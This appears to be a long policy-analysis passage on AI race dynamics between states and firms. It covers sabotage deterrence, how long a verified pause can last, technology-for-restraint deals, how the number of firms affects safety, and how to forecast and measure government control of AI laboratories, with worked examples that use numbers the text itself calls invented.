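In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of attack could keep the peace. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, because that state might lose control of its AI or might succeed. Sabotage could begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and escalate to physical strikes on data centres. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and say that the leading AI powers are already in it.

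In the opening table, deterrence works by reducing the value of racing alone. Suppose successful sabotage brings the leader back to an even race, where the leader gets 2 instead of 4. If sabotage is more than 50% likely to succeed, racing alone is worth less on average than the 3 the leader gets from a mutual pause, so the leader does better by joining the pause.

The rival must also be willing to attack. It gets 1 if it does nothing and 2 if it restores an even race. If sabotage might also start a war worth −10, the rival gains from successful sabotage only if the chance of war is below about 8%. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two Cold War cases as evidence that states may seriously consider preventive attacks. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme. But neither attack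 took place, which suggests that states may also decide to live with a frightening rival.

Sabotage is harder to time than nuclear retaliation because it has to come before the other side achieves dominance, while a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) describes an 18-month takeoff in which the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three. If a rival needed four months to detect the danger and carry out an attack, it would have to start by month 14, before the leader was halfway.

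The rival would also have to know how far the leader had got. It can see large data centres, but not how good the software inside them is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI capability can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that current measurements are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same project and disagree about whether it was close to dominance. A government might attack a commercial project by mistake, or wait too long to act.

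Hendrycks and colleagues propose making data centres more transparent, telling rivals in advance how each side would escalate, and building AI infrastructure far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. These measures would make the threat of attack clearer and easier to carry out. But a government serious about winning would have good reason to hide and protect its data centres instead.

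Covert sabotage could also make war more likely. A state might enter a crisis without knowing that an enemy had compromised its systems, so both sides could expect to win. And if sabotage only delayed the leader, rivals would have to repeat it, risking war each time. The threat of sabotage could still make a government more cautious, but it seems a fragile basis for long-term peace, especially in a fast takeoff.

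### How long a pause can last

Inspections are a less dangerous way to stop a rival from getting ahead, but they have to reveal cheating in time for the other side to respond. Gan calculates how long two countries could maintain a pause before inspections that met this requirement became too expensive.

In the main example, the follower is six months behind the leader. If the leader pauses and the follower keeps going, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, rather than six, because it has less left to copy as the gap closes. At first, 81% of its progress comes from copying the leader. If both countries agree to pause and the follower cheats, the leader has 12 months to notice and restart.

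This response window shrinks even if both countries comply. They keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project that starts later has more computing power and catches up sooner.

Gan assumes that each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from an uninterrupted pause and 1 from an open race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it goes undetected, but only 1 if it is caught in time for its rival to restart. Cheating therefore leaves a country worse off if the chance of being caught within that window is at least 32%. The shorter the window, the more intensive monitoring must be to reach 32%. A pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than that.

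| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost of monitoring passes 1.5 after 18.9 months, and the agreement is then no longer workable. Halving that cost would keep the agreement workable until month 31.8, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. If the countries also had to do equal amounts of safety research and could verify this, a pause would be safer and more valuable, and the agreement would stay workable until month 25.5. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would be workable only until month 10.9. An agreement to stop adding computing power would therefore keep this window from shrinking.

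These limits are much shorter than the five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, in the AI Futures Project's "Plan A" for the United States and China. In Gan's model, a pause could last that long only with much cheaper monitoring or some other safeguard.

Agreements are harder between countries with similar resources. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months without copying anything. At the standard price of monitoring, these two countries could never start an agreement. At half that price they could, but the window for an agreement would still shrink.

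The dates come from invented payoffs and depend heavily on two assumptions. One is that an open race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, whereas Gan's takeoff model gives 80%. With the higher figure, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than restart the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible at first. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a restart less dangerous. At 80%, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

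The other assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the same example, a leader that waited out a 36-month pause while the follower cheated would fall behind but still finish the takeoff first, because its research is much faster. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating.

In Gan's model, a leader that paused for 12 months without an agreement, to do safety research, would cut the worldwide probability of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, almost as low as the 27% from a joint pause. But a legal ceiling on monthly risk that applied only to the leader would raise the probability to 97%, because it would slow the leader late in the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous, and let a less careful follower catch up.

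All these figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other country's AI. If the follower carries on until it finishes too, the leader's pause leaves a 94% risk. Whether a country should slow down alone therefore depends partly on whether finishing first would let it end that danger, which the model assumes without explaining how.

### Trading technology for restraint

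A leader could also offer its rival something in return for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a deal in which the rival stops its AI research and the leader shares older discoveries. Research in the model can cause accidents that hurt both countries, so the deal reduces danger as well as duplicated work.

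Under the deal, the laggard stops its research, and the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both race. The leader does not share its final breakthrough, so the deal guarantees that the leader wins.

When ordinary AI brings large benefits, the deal may work only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it works if the leader is two discoveries ahead. A laggard one discovery behind would rather race, because it might win. If the gap is three or more, the leader would rather stop sharing, because it will probably win anyway. When the benefits of ordinary AI are low, a very large gap can prevent a race without any deal, because the laggard gives up.

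Higher stakes can make this deal easier to reach. In the same example, if the harm of losing falls from 4 to 1, the deal is impossible at any gap, because the leader no longer fears losing enough to concede anything.

If the leader paid the laggard to stay out of the race instead of sharing technology, the gap between them would grow. Once the laggard was too far behind to race, the leader could stop paying. A laggard that saw this coming might refuse the money and race now. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. In Gan's model, however, a closer follower leaves less time to respond to cheating, so this closeness can also make a pause harder to police.

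Stafford and Trager find that some deals hold even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research. This is more likely when the final breakthrough is far off, or when accidents are common or severe, because cheating then has real downsides and offers only a small chance of winning soon.

Their historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed on a simple ban. Other countries objected, and the final treaty of 1968 added a commitment to share peaceful nuclear technology. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. But security guarantees also helped limit the spread of weapons, and some studies find that states receiving civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to seek them.

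The nuclear comparison is also weak because inspectors can often distinguish a power station from a bomb programme, whereas the techniques behind useful AI may be the same ones that lead to superintelligence. The laggard also has to accept certain defeat, which it might do if the winner's advantage were limited. But a state that expected the winner to dominate it would need much stronger assurances than access to last year's technology.

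### What each argument predicts

Each argument predicts something that outsiders could observe, though sabotage and secret research may stay hidden for years.

| Argument | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (Abraham and colleagues, low shared harm) | Both states accelerate, even when each can check on the other | A lasting mutual pause with no threat of retaliation |
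| Mutual sabotage (Root) | Rivals sabotage each other even when neither is close to dominance | Rivals with the means to sabotage each other leave each other alone |
| Trust dilemma (Katzke and Futerman) | States that fear a race accept inspections and pause | A state refuses a pause that it believes it can verify |
| Deterrence by sabotage (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A state close to dominance slows down, or rivals attack its project | Rivals recognise a bid for dominance and let it succeed |
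| Shrinking response window (Gan) | Inspections become stricter during a pause, or the pause ends early | A long pause survives growing compute without stricter or cheaper monitoring |
| Technology sharing (Stafford and Trager) | A leader shares older AI with a fairly close rival, which stops competing | The rival takes the technology and keeps racing openly |

We can't tell from acceleration alone whether two states are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, because mutual racing is an equilibrium in both. The clearest test would be to offer them a pause with inspections that both governments considered reliable. If they accepted, distrust had probably kept them racing, but if they still refused, at least one of them most likely preferred racing to mutual restraint.

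## What the models predict about governments taking control

Most race models build in an assumption about state control, so they can't predict it. Some treat a country and its laboratories as a single player, so American companies in Root's game can't disagree with the US government. Others leave governments out. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that decide when to stop developing a dangerous technology, and add in a footnote that the players could also be countries. Even if the players are countries, they can't make rules for the companies on their territory, which only governments can do.

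Predictions about state control come mostly from essays and scenarios based on informal reasoning about what a government would want. One formal model from 2026 partly addresses the question by adding a public developer to a race between firms.

### Why the number of firms matters

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety delays AGI but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that hurts every firm regardless of which one caused it.

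Earlier models that trade safety for speed have the same tension. This one adds market structure, meaning how many firms there are and how much each can spend. A small example with invented numbers, which is not from the paper, shows why that matters:

- The firms share a fixed pool of resources equally. If they spent all of it on speed, AGI would arrive after one year on average. If they spent half, it would take two years.
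- A firm that spends 20% of its resources on speed has a 20% chance of causing doom if it wins, and the same rule applies to any other percentage.
- The winner gets 100 if its AGI is safe, and doom costs every firm 100. Firms discount future payoffs by 5% a year.

Suppose there are n firms, one of them spends a share x of its resources on speed, and each of the others spends a share y. The first firm's expected payoff is:

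[x × (100 − 200x) − (n − 1) × 100y²] ÷ [0.05n + x + (n − 1)y]

The first term in the numerator is what the firm expects from winning, and the second is the damage it expects if a rival wins. The denominator accounts for how long the race lasts. In equilibrium, all firms choose the same share.

| Number of firms | Share spent on speed, and chance of doom | Average time to AGI | Expected payoff for each firm |
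|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 8.6 years | 54 |
| 2 | 21% | 4.7 years | 15 |
| 3 | 25% | 4.0 years | 0 |
| 5 | 28% | 3.6 years | −11 |

The industry has the same total resources in every row. Splitting them among more firms moves money from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same pattern in their model.

The model also has a critical market size, which is three firms in this example. Firms expect to gain from AGI if there are fewer than that, but if there are more, they race even though they expect to lose. With five firms, each expects a payoff of −11, but a firm that stopped working on speed while the others carried on would expect −23, because it would face almost the same danger with no chance of the prize. All five would be better off if nobody built AGI, but none can bring that about alone.

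This resembles Tan's "suicide region", in which a player deploys a dangerous system because its rival is about to, except that here competition helps determine the probability of disaster, which Tan takes as given. The critical size also depends on the stakes. In the example, it equals 2 plus the prize divided by each firm's loss from doom, so it would be four firms if that loss were 50 instead of 100.

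Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also lowers the chance of doom if the market is below the critical size, but raises it if the market is above. In the example, doubling each firm's resources lowers the chance from 21.4% to 20.8% with two firms and raises it from 27.8% to 28.2% with five. These changes are small, but they imply that a limit on computing power could make a race between a few firms more dangerous.

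One way to explain the reversal is impatience. When there are few firms, AGI benefits them on average, so they dislike waiting for it. Extra resources shorten the wait, which makes them more willing to be careful. When there are many firms, AGI harms them on average, so they are careful partly to delay it. Extra resources reduce the delay they can gain this way, so they become less careful.

### What mergers and a public project could do

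In this model's example, merging five firms into two cuts the chance of doom from 28% to 21%, and merging them into a monopoly cuts it to 12%. But the monopoly takes five years longer than the five firms to produce AGI. If AGI would cure diseases, that delay would do great harm, which may be why Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say only that consolidation can improve welfare "in some environments".

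The model also assumes that a merged firm behaves as one decision-maker. *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a forum essay, points out that teams could still race each other inside a single project. It adds that regulation can reduce racing without a merger, and that competition sometimes makes companies safer, because they examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

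An earlier model by one of the same economists implies the opposite. In Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, players compete by choosing how much of an unsafe activity to engage in, and a catastrophe threatens all of them if the activity passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. If that is right, merging five companies into one American project and one Chinese project would create the most dangerous number of competitors. The newer model supports merging because its firms have a limited budget, and whatever they spend on speed they can't spend on safety. It isn't obvious which model fits AI better, so advice to merge the companies should come with a good deal of doubt.

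A government could also enter the race with its own cautious project. If the five firms in the example face a public developer that matches their combined resources but spends only 10% of its own on speed, the chance of doom falls from 28% to 23%. The firms hardly change their behaviour, so almost all of the improvement comes from the races that the public project wins.

A second benefit is that a safe public project would encourage private competitors to be more careful, according to an article from the policy school where two of the economists work (UChicago Harris, 2026). This makes sense because losing to a careful rival is less frightening than losing to a reckless one. But a public project is also one more rival, which gives firms a reason to hurry. In the example, two firms facing a public project as big as one of them raise their spending on speed from 21% to 23%. The overall chance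 of doom still falls slightly, to 20%.

The public project helps only if it stays cautious. If it has the same resources as one of the five firms and behaves like a sixth firm, the chance of doom rises to 29%.

A government might be able to prevent a disaster without owning the firms, by inspecting both and telling each what the other is doing. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger lasts until both firms stop. If each firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, it would rather stop second, once it has confirmation. Both firms may race until disaster strikes if this news travels very slowly, but they eventually stop in every equilibrium if it travels quickly enough. In the model, faster news can also tempt a firm to wait for confirmation, so better monitoring doesn't help at every stage.

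### A good reason to enter is not a forecast

These results show what might happen if a government entered the race, but not that one will. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* assumes that the helpful public project is cautious. A real government would have to notice the danger, care more about reducing it than about beating other countries, and stay cautious when a rival appeared to be getting ahead.

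The last condition is the hardest to meet. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, the commission wanted this programme to race to AGI, which is nearly the opposite of what the cautious entrant in the model does. *Safety Features* takes no position on whether a centralised project is likely or desirable, and warns that one without enough caution and security could leave the country less safe than it is now.

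One reason governments might become more involved, according to the model, is that companies may ask them to. Above the critical market size, every firm would gain from a rule that slowed all of them equally. UChicago Harris reports Bueno de Mesquita's view that firms may therefore support regulation out of self-interest, since common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. This helps explain why some AI executives ask for rules while spending billions on the race. But it predicts demand for regulation rather than for nationalisation, in which owners would lose their companies.

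### Predictions of a state-led project

Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that there will be "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expects the national security agencies to step in as the race intensifies, because he thinks no startup can handle superintelligence.

He argues that companies will keep increasing their spending and computing power and improving their algorithms until AI can do every job that consists of thinking, and that this AI will be essential to military competition. He therefore expects the US government to take over AI research and the main data centres, and to guard their secrets in a race against China. He presents this as what will happen, whether or not anyone likes it.

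*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts the first two steps but denies that a government takeover follows from them. That inference seems to be the weak point in Aschenbrenner's argument. The US armed forces depend on fighter jets and satellites but buy both from private companies. The argument works only if AI is also too powerful, or too easy to steal, for a contract with a private company to be enough.

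The risk of theft may be his best argument. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a RAND report which found that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models without government help. But help with security doesn't require a takeover either. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, starts from the same weakness and proposes that the government act as the companies' security partner, modeled on the public-private partnership that sped up vaccine development during the coronavirus pandemic. The piece also describes a forecasting exercise in which a second Manhattan Project was judged unfeasible, given the administration's view of the government's role in the economy. That objection is political, so a new president or a serious accident could weaken it.

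Aschenbrenner's forecast of "some form of government AGI project" is less precise than it looks, because it could mean either a takeover of every major laboratory or a modest public programme alongside them. The second would be much easier to predict and would provide little evidence about nationalisation.

Other analysts expect a heavily state-sponsored race, without naming a date. They argue that if AI progress is fast, access to the best AI will decide nearly everything in world politics. Once AI automates AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow, so no superpower can risk falling behind. They therefore expect each to provide money and security on a scale that companies can't match. They expect the race to end with one country dominating the rest, humans losing control of AI, or a country that is falling behind starting a war.

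Their prediction assumes that the superpowers fail to agree on limits and that AI keeps improving until it can automate research. If progress stalls before then, they think the future is much harder to predict. The evidence in the earlier section on leads doesn't fully support the claim that a leader's advantage can only grow, since rivals may be able to copy or steal much of what the leader discovers.

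This forecast covers both a national project and private companies with state backing, so it could be completely right about the race even if no government took over a company.

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of how a fast takeoff might unfold. A scenario is more useful for showing how events could lead to one another than for estimating how likely they are. The group also sorts possible futures by how much governments cooperate. Its *Early US policy priorities for AGI* describes Plan A as an agreement to slow the takeoff, mainly between the United States and China, with measures such as chip tracking so each side can check on the other. Plan B, which the group nicknames "burn the lead", also depends on the US government's support. Both plans require government involvement, but someone could agree that Plan A is the best one available and still doubt that any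 government will adopt it.

### Predictions of staged control

The proponents of soft nationalisation, introduced in the first section, start from many of the same facts but expect the government to take over only as a last resort. They noted in 2024 that private American companies led AI development, that advanced AI would affect national security, and that the US government considers technological superiority essential.

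They doubted an outright takeover, partly because American policymakers tend to believe that private competition produces more innovation than public management. Google, Microsoft and Meta were also each worth more than a trillion dollars and had built their AI laboratories into the rest of their businesses. Taking the laboratories away would damage the companies' long-term plans, wipe out a great deal of shareholder wealth and provoke enormous legal resistance. The government also might not need to own the laboratories, since it could control military uses of AI and exports to China while leaving most commercial uses alone.

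One critic replied that these are reasons not to nationalise an ordinary industry, but that officials would find a way around the legal and financial obstacles if they became convinced that superintelligence could decide the fate of the country. The two sides disagree mainly about how worried the government will become, and how quickly. The proponents expected government involvement to grow over two to five years from 2024, or until sometime between 2026 and 2029, and thought officials would try many smaller measures in that time.

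Control could also begin informally. Officials might visit the leading laboratories and ask to be kept up to date, without issuing any order. Companies would have good reason to cooperate because they would know the government could turn to harsher measures. Such an arrangement would require few resources and be almost invisible to outsiders, so a country could be well into staged control before there was any public sign of it.

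The Cairo Review identifies the late 2020s as the important period, as intelligence agencies want the best models, companies need government help with chips and electricity, and competition with China makes each advance a security issue. It predicts that the leading American laboratories will end up like defence contractors, with private owners, security clearances, compulsory reporting and a duty to put the government first in a crisis. It also predicts that a direct takeover would lead to lengthy constitutional, antitrust and compensation disputes.

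Beijing has far more power over its companies than Washington has, so it has less need to seize them, according to the Cairo Review. It can influence an AI company through registration rules, security reviews, state purchasing and access to computing power. A takeover might also drive away the engineers and competition that made the company valuable.

The Cairo Review describes several conditions under which Beijing might go further:

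- An indispensable company resists state guidance.
- AI causes a serious accident or political upheaval.
- A war or crisis breaks out, for instance over Taiwan.
- American laboratories cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms whose interests differ from the state's.
- Chinese companies move their computing abroad or otherwise out of the state's reach.

Even then, the journal predicts that the Chinese government would tighten licensing, put more party officials inside companies and give companies direct instructions before formally seizing any of them. If this is right, counting nationalised companies would badly understate state control in China, and China could be one of the last countries to nationalise its laboratories even though it is the most able to do so.

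The two governments could also push each other towards more control. Chinese analysts may conclude that Washington is building a weapon when American engineers work inside an intelligence agency, and American analysts may take Beijing's direction of a Chinese company as evidence that it has already nationalised the industry. The Cairo Review calls this mutual misreading the biggest danger. Because of it, staged control in one country could lead to staged control in the other, even if AI itself had not become more dangerous.

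### When a takeover is worth it

All these forecasts depend on how a government weighs the benefits of control against its drawbacks. No published race model includes this decision, but a simple calculation with invented numbers shows which factors matter.

Suppose a full takeover would bring the government a gain of 10 in security and influence. It would also delay research while staff left, lawyers argued and officials learned how to run a laboratory. The government counts that delay as a loss of 12 and the political damage as a loss of 3. Partial control, such as reporting and permission requirements, brings a gain of 7 and a total loss of 3. Doing nothing is worth 0.

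| Situation | Full takeover | Partial control | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 10 − 12 − 3 = −5 | 7 − 3 = 4 | Partial control |
| A crisis raises the gain from a takeover | 25 − 12 − 3 = 10 | 7 − 3 = 4 | Full takeover |

With these costs, the gain from a takeover has to exceed 19 before the government prefers it to partial control. The general condition is:

extra gain from a takeover > extra cost of delay + extra political cost

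"Extra" means compared with partial control, but a takeover also has to be better than doing nothing. Suppose partial control fails completely, so that its gain falls from 7 to 0. Partial control is then worth −3 and a takeover is still worth −5, so the government does best by doing nothing. In this calculation, a takeover is the best last resort only if the stakes are high, even when milder measures have failed.

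The Cairo Review names four events that could move the US government towards operational control of the laboratories, or even further. The calculation suggests that two of them could make this either more or less likely.

| Trigger | How it favours a takeover | How it could count against one |
|---|---|---|
| A model crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, for example in hacking or biology | Control becomes more valuable | No obvious effect |
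| The government learns of a major advance too late, or can't evaluate it | Partial control works less well | No obvious effect |
| The armed forces come to depend on the most advanced AI | Guaranteed access becomes more valuable | Interrupting the laboratories would weaken the armed forces |
| A rival makes a breakthrough | Control becomes more valuable | Any delay helps the rival |

The political cost can change too. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* notes that the president might use the Defense Production Act to reserve the necessary computing power for a government project. That could effectively ban training the most advanced models anywhere else, which would be close to nationalisation without a change of ownership. Whether the law allows this without approval from Congress or the courts is disputed. If it does, partial control could achieve much of what a takeover would,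 and the government would have less reason to attempt one.

### Why a faster takeoff could push either way

A faster takeoff could make nationalisation more or less likely. It gives the government more to gain by controlling a technology that may soon outclass every other, but it also makes an interruption more damaging. The same six-month lag can mean a much larger gap late in a takeoff than at the start (see the section on leads). A country whose takeover stopped its leading laboratories for six months might therefore barely notice early in a takeoff, but lose its lead near the end.

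Suppose a faster takeoff raises the gain from full control from 10 to 25, as the crisis did, while partial control is still worth 4. If the loss from delay rises only from 12 to 15, a takeover is worth 25 − 15 − 3 = 7, and the government nationalises. If the loss rises to 30, a takeover is worth −8, and the government settles for partial control. It prefers a takeover only when the loss from delay is below 18. Two forecasters who agree on how fast the takeoff will be could therefore make opposite predictions about nationalisation if they disagree about how badly a takeover would disrupt research.

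Partial control may also lose value in a fast takeoff. Reporting rules and permits need time to work, and an inspector who needs three months to evaluate a model is of little use if the company has built a better one by then. This gives the government more reason to take over, provided a takeover is worth more than doing nothing. But a government that has to pass new laws and recruit experts may not manage a takeover before the takeoff ends.

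All of this assumes that the government wants to avoid delay. A government that fears losing control of AI more than it fears its rivals might welcome a delay. If it valued the delay at +12 instead of −12, a takeover in normal times would be worth 10 + 12 − 3 = 19, far more than partial control. Such a government might nationalise the laboratories to slow them down, and a faster takeoff would give it more reason to do so. Nationalisation could therefore take the form Aschenbrenner forecasts, which would speed up the race, or that of the cautious public project in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which would calm it.

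Early in a takeoff, a government loses little by interrupting the laboratories, but officials have little evidence that AI is about to become decisive. By the time the evidence is convincing, stopping the laboratories for even a few weeks may cause a greater loss than the government will accept.

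## How the predictions can be tested

Some definitions of nationalisation are broad enough to cover things governments already do. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and dependence on government contracts as nationalisation, and concludes that it has already begun. The R Street Institute counts equity stakes and wealth-sharing deals as "soft" nationalisation. Under the broadest definition, a prediction of nationalisation had come true by July 2026, although no government had taken over a leading laboratory.

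### How statisticians decide who controls a company

Statistical offices need a narrower definition because they have to sort companies into the public and private sectors. The UK's Office for National Statistics asks whether public bodies can determine a company's general policy, such as its business strategy and pay. If they can, the company belongs to the public sector, even if officials never interfere in its daily work.

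The ONS uses nine indicators of control. Any one of three is enough alone: a majority of the votes, power over most appointments to the board, or power over most appointments to its main committees. The others, which include limits on borrowing and "golden shares" (shares with special rights such as a veto), usually count only in combination.

The UK government acquired 43% of Lloyds Banking Group during the financial crisis and imposed other requirements on it, so the Office for National Statistics reclassified the bank as part of the public sector. Open Ownership's *Defining and capturing data on the ownership and control of state-owned enterprises* describes a rule for oil and mining companies that counts a company as state-owned only if the government owns at least 50% of the shares plus one. Lloyds would have remained classified as private under that rule.

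A government can also control a company without owning any of it. In early 2020, many British train companies signed emergency agreements under which the government took on almost all their financial risk. The companies could no longer borrow, and they needed a minister's permission to cut fares or change the size of their workforce by more than 5%. The Office for National Statistics decided that the companies were under public control.

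The size of a government's stake is a poor measure of its control. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) reports that the US government's stake of nearly 10% in Intel came without board seats. The government's golden share in US Steel carries a board seat, vetoes over key decisions and the power to block the relocation of assets, according to ECGI (2026), a corporate governance institute.

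The statisticians' test works well for a takeover, but it is too strict for staged control. Under the test, regulation counts as public control only if it effectively dictates the company's general policy. A developer that needed a licence to release its most dangerous models would probably still count as private, even though the licence would be a large step in staged control.

In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) propose a more gradual measure. They divide a country's domestically controlled AI computing power by the total it can use, which gives a score from 0 to 1, and do the same for frontier models (the most advanced ones). These scores measure national control, so a country whose private companies supplied all its computing would score 1 even if its government had no say over them. But the same method could measure government control. If officials decided how companies used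 20% of domestic AI computing, the score would be 0.2.

### Seven indicators

The table adapts these rules to AI. A "leading developer" is one whose best public model at least matches the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months earlier. Other people might reasonably choose different thresholds, but they have to choose them before they see the result.

| Indicator | Threshold | Public source | Unclear cases |
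|---|---|---|---|
| Government equity and voting rights | The government has most of the votes in a leading developer, or can appoint most of its board | Stock market filings, published deals | A smaller or non-voting stake counts only if other powers let the government set general policy |
| Compulsory production or access orders | A binding order makes a leading developer supply models, staff or computing | Official gazettes, court records | A request does not count, even if the company complies |
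| Power to block a release | A law requires permission for releases, or a binding order stops one | Laws, export-control notices, company statements | Voluntary reviews do not count, and emergency powers count only once officials use them |
| Classified share of frontier work | Over half of a leading developer's research computing goes to classified projects | Budgets, contract notices, company reports | "Unknown" if the plausible range includes half; sales of ordinary models to spy agencies do not count |
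| Clearance and travel rules | Most of a leading developer's researchers need government clearance or permission to travel | Regulations, job advertisements | A company's own rules do not count |
| State allocation of chips and power | The government decides which developers get over a quarter of new domestic AI chips, or of the electricity for AI data centres | Allocation orders, grid regulators, state plans | Subsidies and limits on chip exports do not count |
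| Number of independent leading developers | Only one remains in the country for a full year | Model rankings, merger filings | Developers under one owner or one government command count as one |

Some cases will still need judgement, such as when a government holds most of a developer's shares but none of the votes. *Commission Directive 2006/111/EC* (2006) presumes that a government dominates a company if it holds most of the capital, whereas the ONS's automatic tests are based on votes and appointments.

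Options to buy shares are also difficult to classify. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* reports that the US government can buy another 5% of Intel if the company loses majority control of its chip factories. The government may never use this option, but it gives Intel a reason to keep that control. The European Commission's *The government accounts*, which contains rules the ONS applies, treats such an option as relevant if it influences the company's general policy. Two people should classify each case independently and publish how often they disagree.

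The next table shows what each indicator would mean if it crossed its threshold. The "commercial account" is the view that governments will mostly remain customers and ordinary regulators of private AI companies.

| Indicator | Supports | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Equity and voting rights | Formal takeover | Staged control, which expects private ownership to last |
| Compulsory orders | Staged control or a takeover | Commercial account |
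| Power to block a release | Staged control | Commercial account |
| Classified share | State-led project | Commercial account |
| Clearance and travel rules | Staged control that turns laboratories into defence contractors | Commercial account |
| Allocation of chips and power | Staged control, or a state-led project if one developer gets most of them | Commercial account |
| One remaining developer | Takeover if the government merged the others; a unipolar outcome if they fell behind | Continued competition between private laboratories |

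Majority state ownership or a forced merger can distinguish a takeover from staged control, though less reliably in China, where the state can direct companies without owning them. Compulsory orders can't distinguish staged control from the early part of a takeover, because both forecasts include them.

### How much an observation counts

An observation favours one account over another only if it was more likely under the first. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the observation favours that account. The numbers in this example are all invented probabilities for a country's position at the end of 2028 under two accounts. In the security-driven account, governments act because they fear dangerous AI and foreign rivals.

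| Outcome | Security-driven account | Commercial account | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged control without a takeover | 60% | 30% | 2 to 1 for security |
| Formal takeover | 30% | 2% | 15 to 1 for security |
| Neither | 10% | 68% | 6.8 to 1 for commercial |

Someone who starts out thinking the two accounts are equally likely should give the security-driven account a probability of 67% after seeing staged control, 94% after a takeover and 13% after neither. Staged control is the most likely outcome under the security-driven account, but it is only weak evidence for that account because it also has a fair chance of happening under the commercial one.

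The result also depends on the starting odds. Someone who began with odds of 10 to 1 against the security-driven account would give it a probability of only 17% after seeing staged control, and 60% after a takeover.

The 15 to 1 ratio depends heavily on the 2% chance of a takeover under the commercial account. If that chance were 10%, the ratio would fall to 3 to 1. It's hard to tell a 2% chance from a 10% chance, so a single dramatic event may be weaker evidence than it seems.

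Counting the same event several times would also be a mistake. Suppose that clearance rules, classified work and a compulsory order each favour the security-driven account 2 to 1. If they are independent, their combined ratio is 8 to 1. But if one military contract led to all three, they are closer to a single observation, and the ratio stays near 2 to 1.

### Missing dates and unmet conditions

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, say that earlier descriptions of how governments might respond to advanced AI are often vague. Their own account gives only loose dates. They expect the US government to "wake up" to human-level AI in the next few years and to start with measures such as better security and export controls. Its involvement could later become a full national project "or some softer version".

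An undated forecast becomes testable if the forecaster gives a probability for each year. Suppose one forecaster gives a takeover a 20% chance each year and another gives it 2%. The chance of three years without a takeover is 51% under the first forecast and 94% under the second, so three such years favour the second by only 1.8 to 1. After ten years without a takeover, the ratio is 7.6 to 1. Someone who predicted a takeover "soon" can therefore reasonably hold that view for several years without one, but not indefinitely.

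Conditional forecasts also need a threshold for the condition. For example, forecasters could agree to call a takeoff fast once the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen for a year at twice its average rate over the previous three years. Anyone forecasting what governments will do in a fast takeoff could also give a probability of state control under slower progress, which people could test before a fast takeoff begins.

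### Secrecy and announcements

Secrecy makes an apparent lack of government control weaker evidence. In the invented example, suppose outsiders miss half of all cases of staged control but always notice a takeover. Under the security-driven account, there is then a 40% chance that they see neither, made up of a 10% chance that neither has happened and a 30% chance that they miss staged control. Under the commercial account, the chance that they see neither is 83%. Seeing neither therefore favours the commercial account by only 2.1 to 1, compared with 6.8 to 1 if outsiders noticed every case.

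Barnett and Scher list ways for governments to detect secret AI projects in other countries. Officials could watch for experts who disappear from public life or stop publishing, track chips, monitor the power grid near data centres and set up whistleblower programmes. Journalists and academics could use some of these methods too. The clues are ambiguous, since a researcher may stop publishing because an employer wants to protect a commercial secret.

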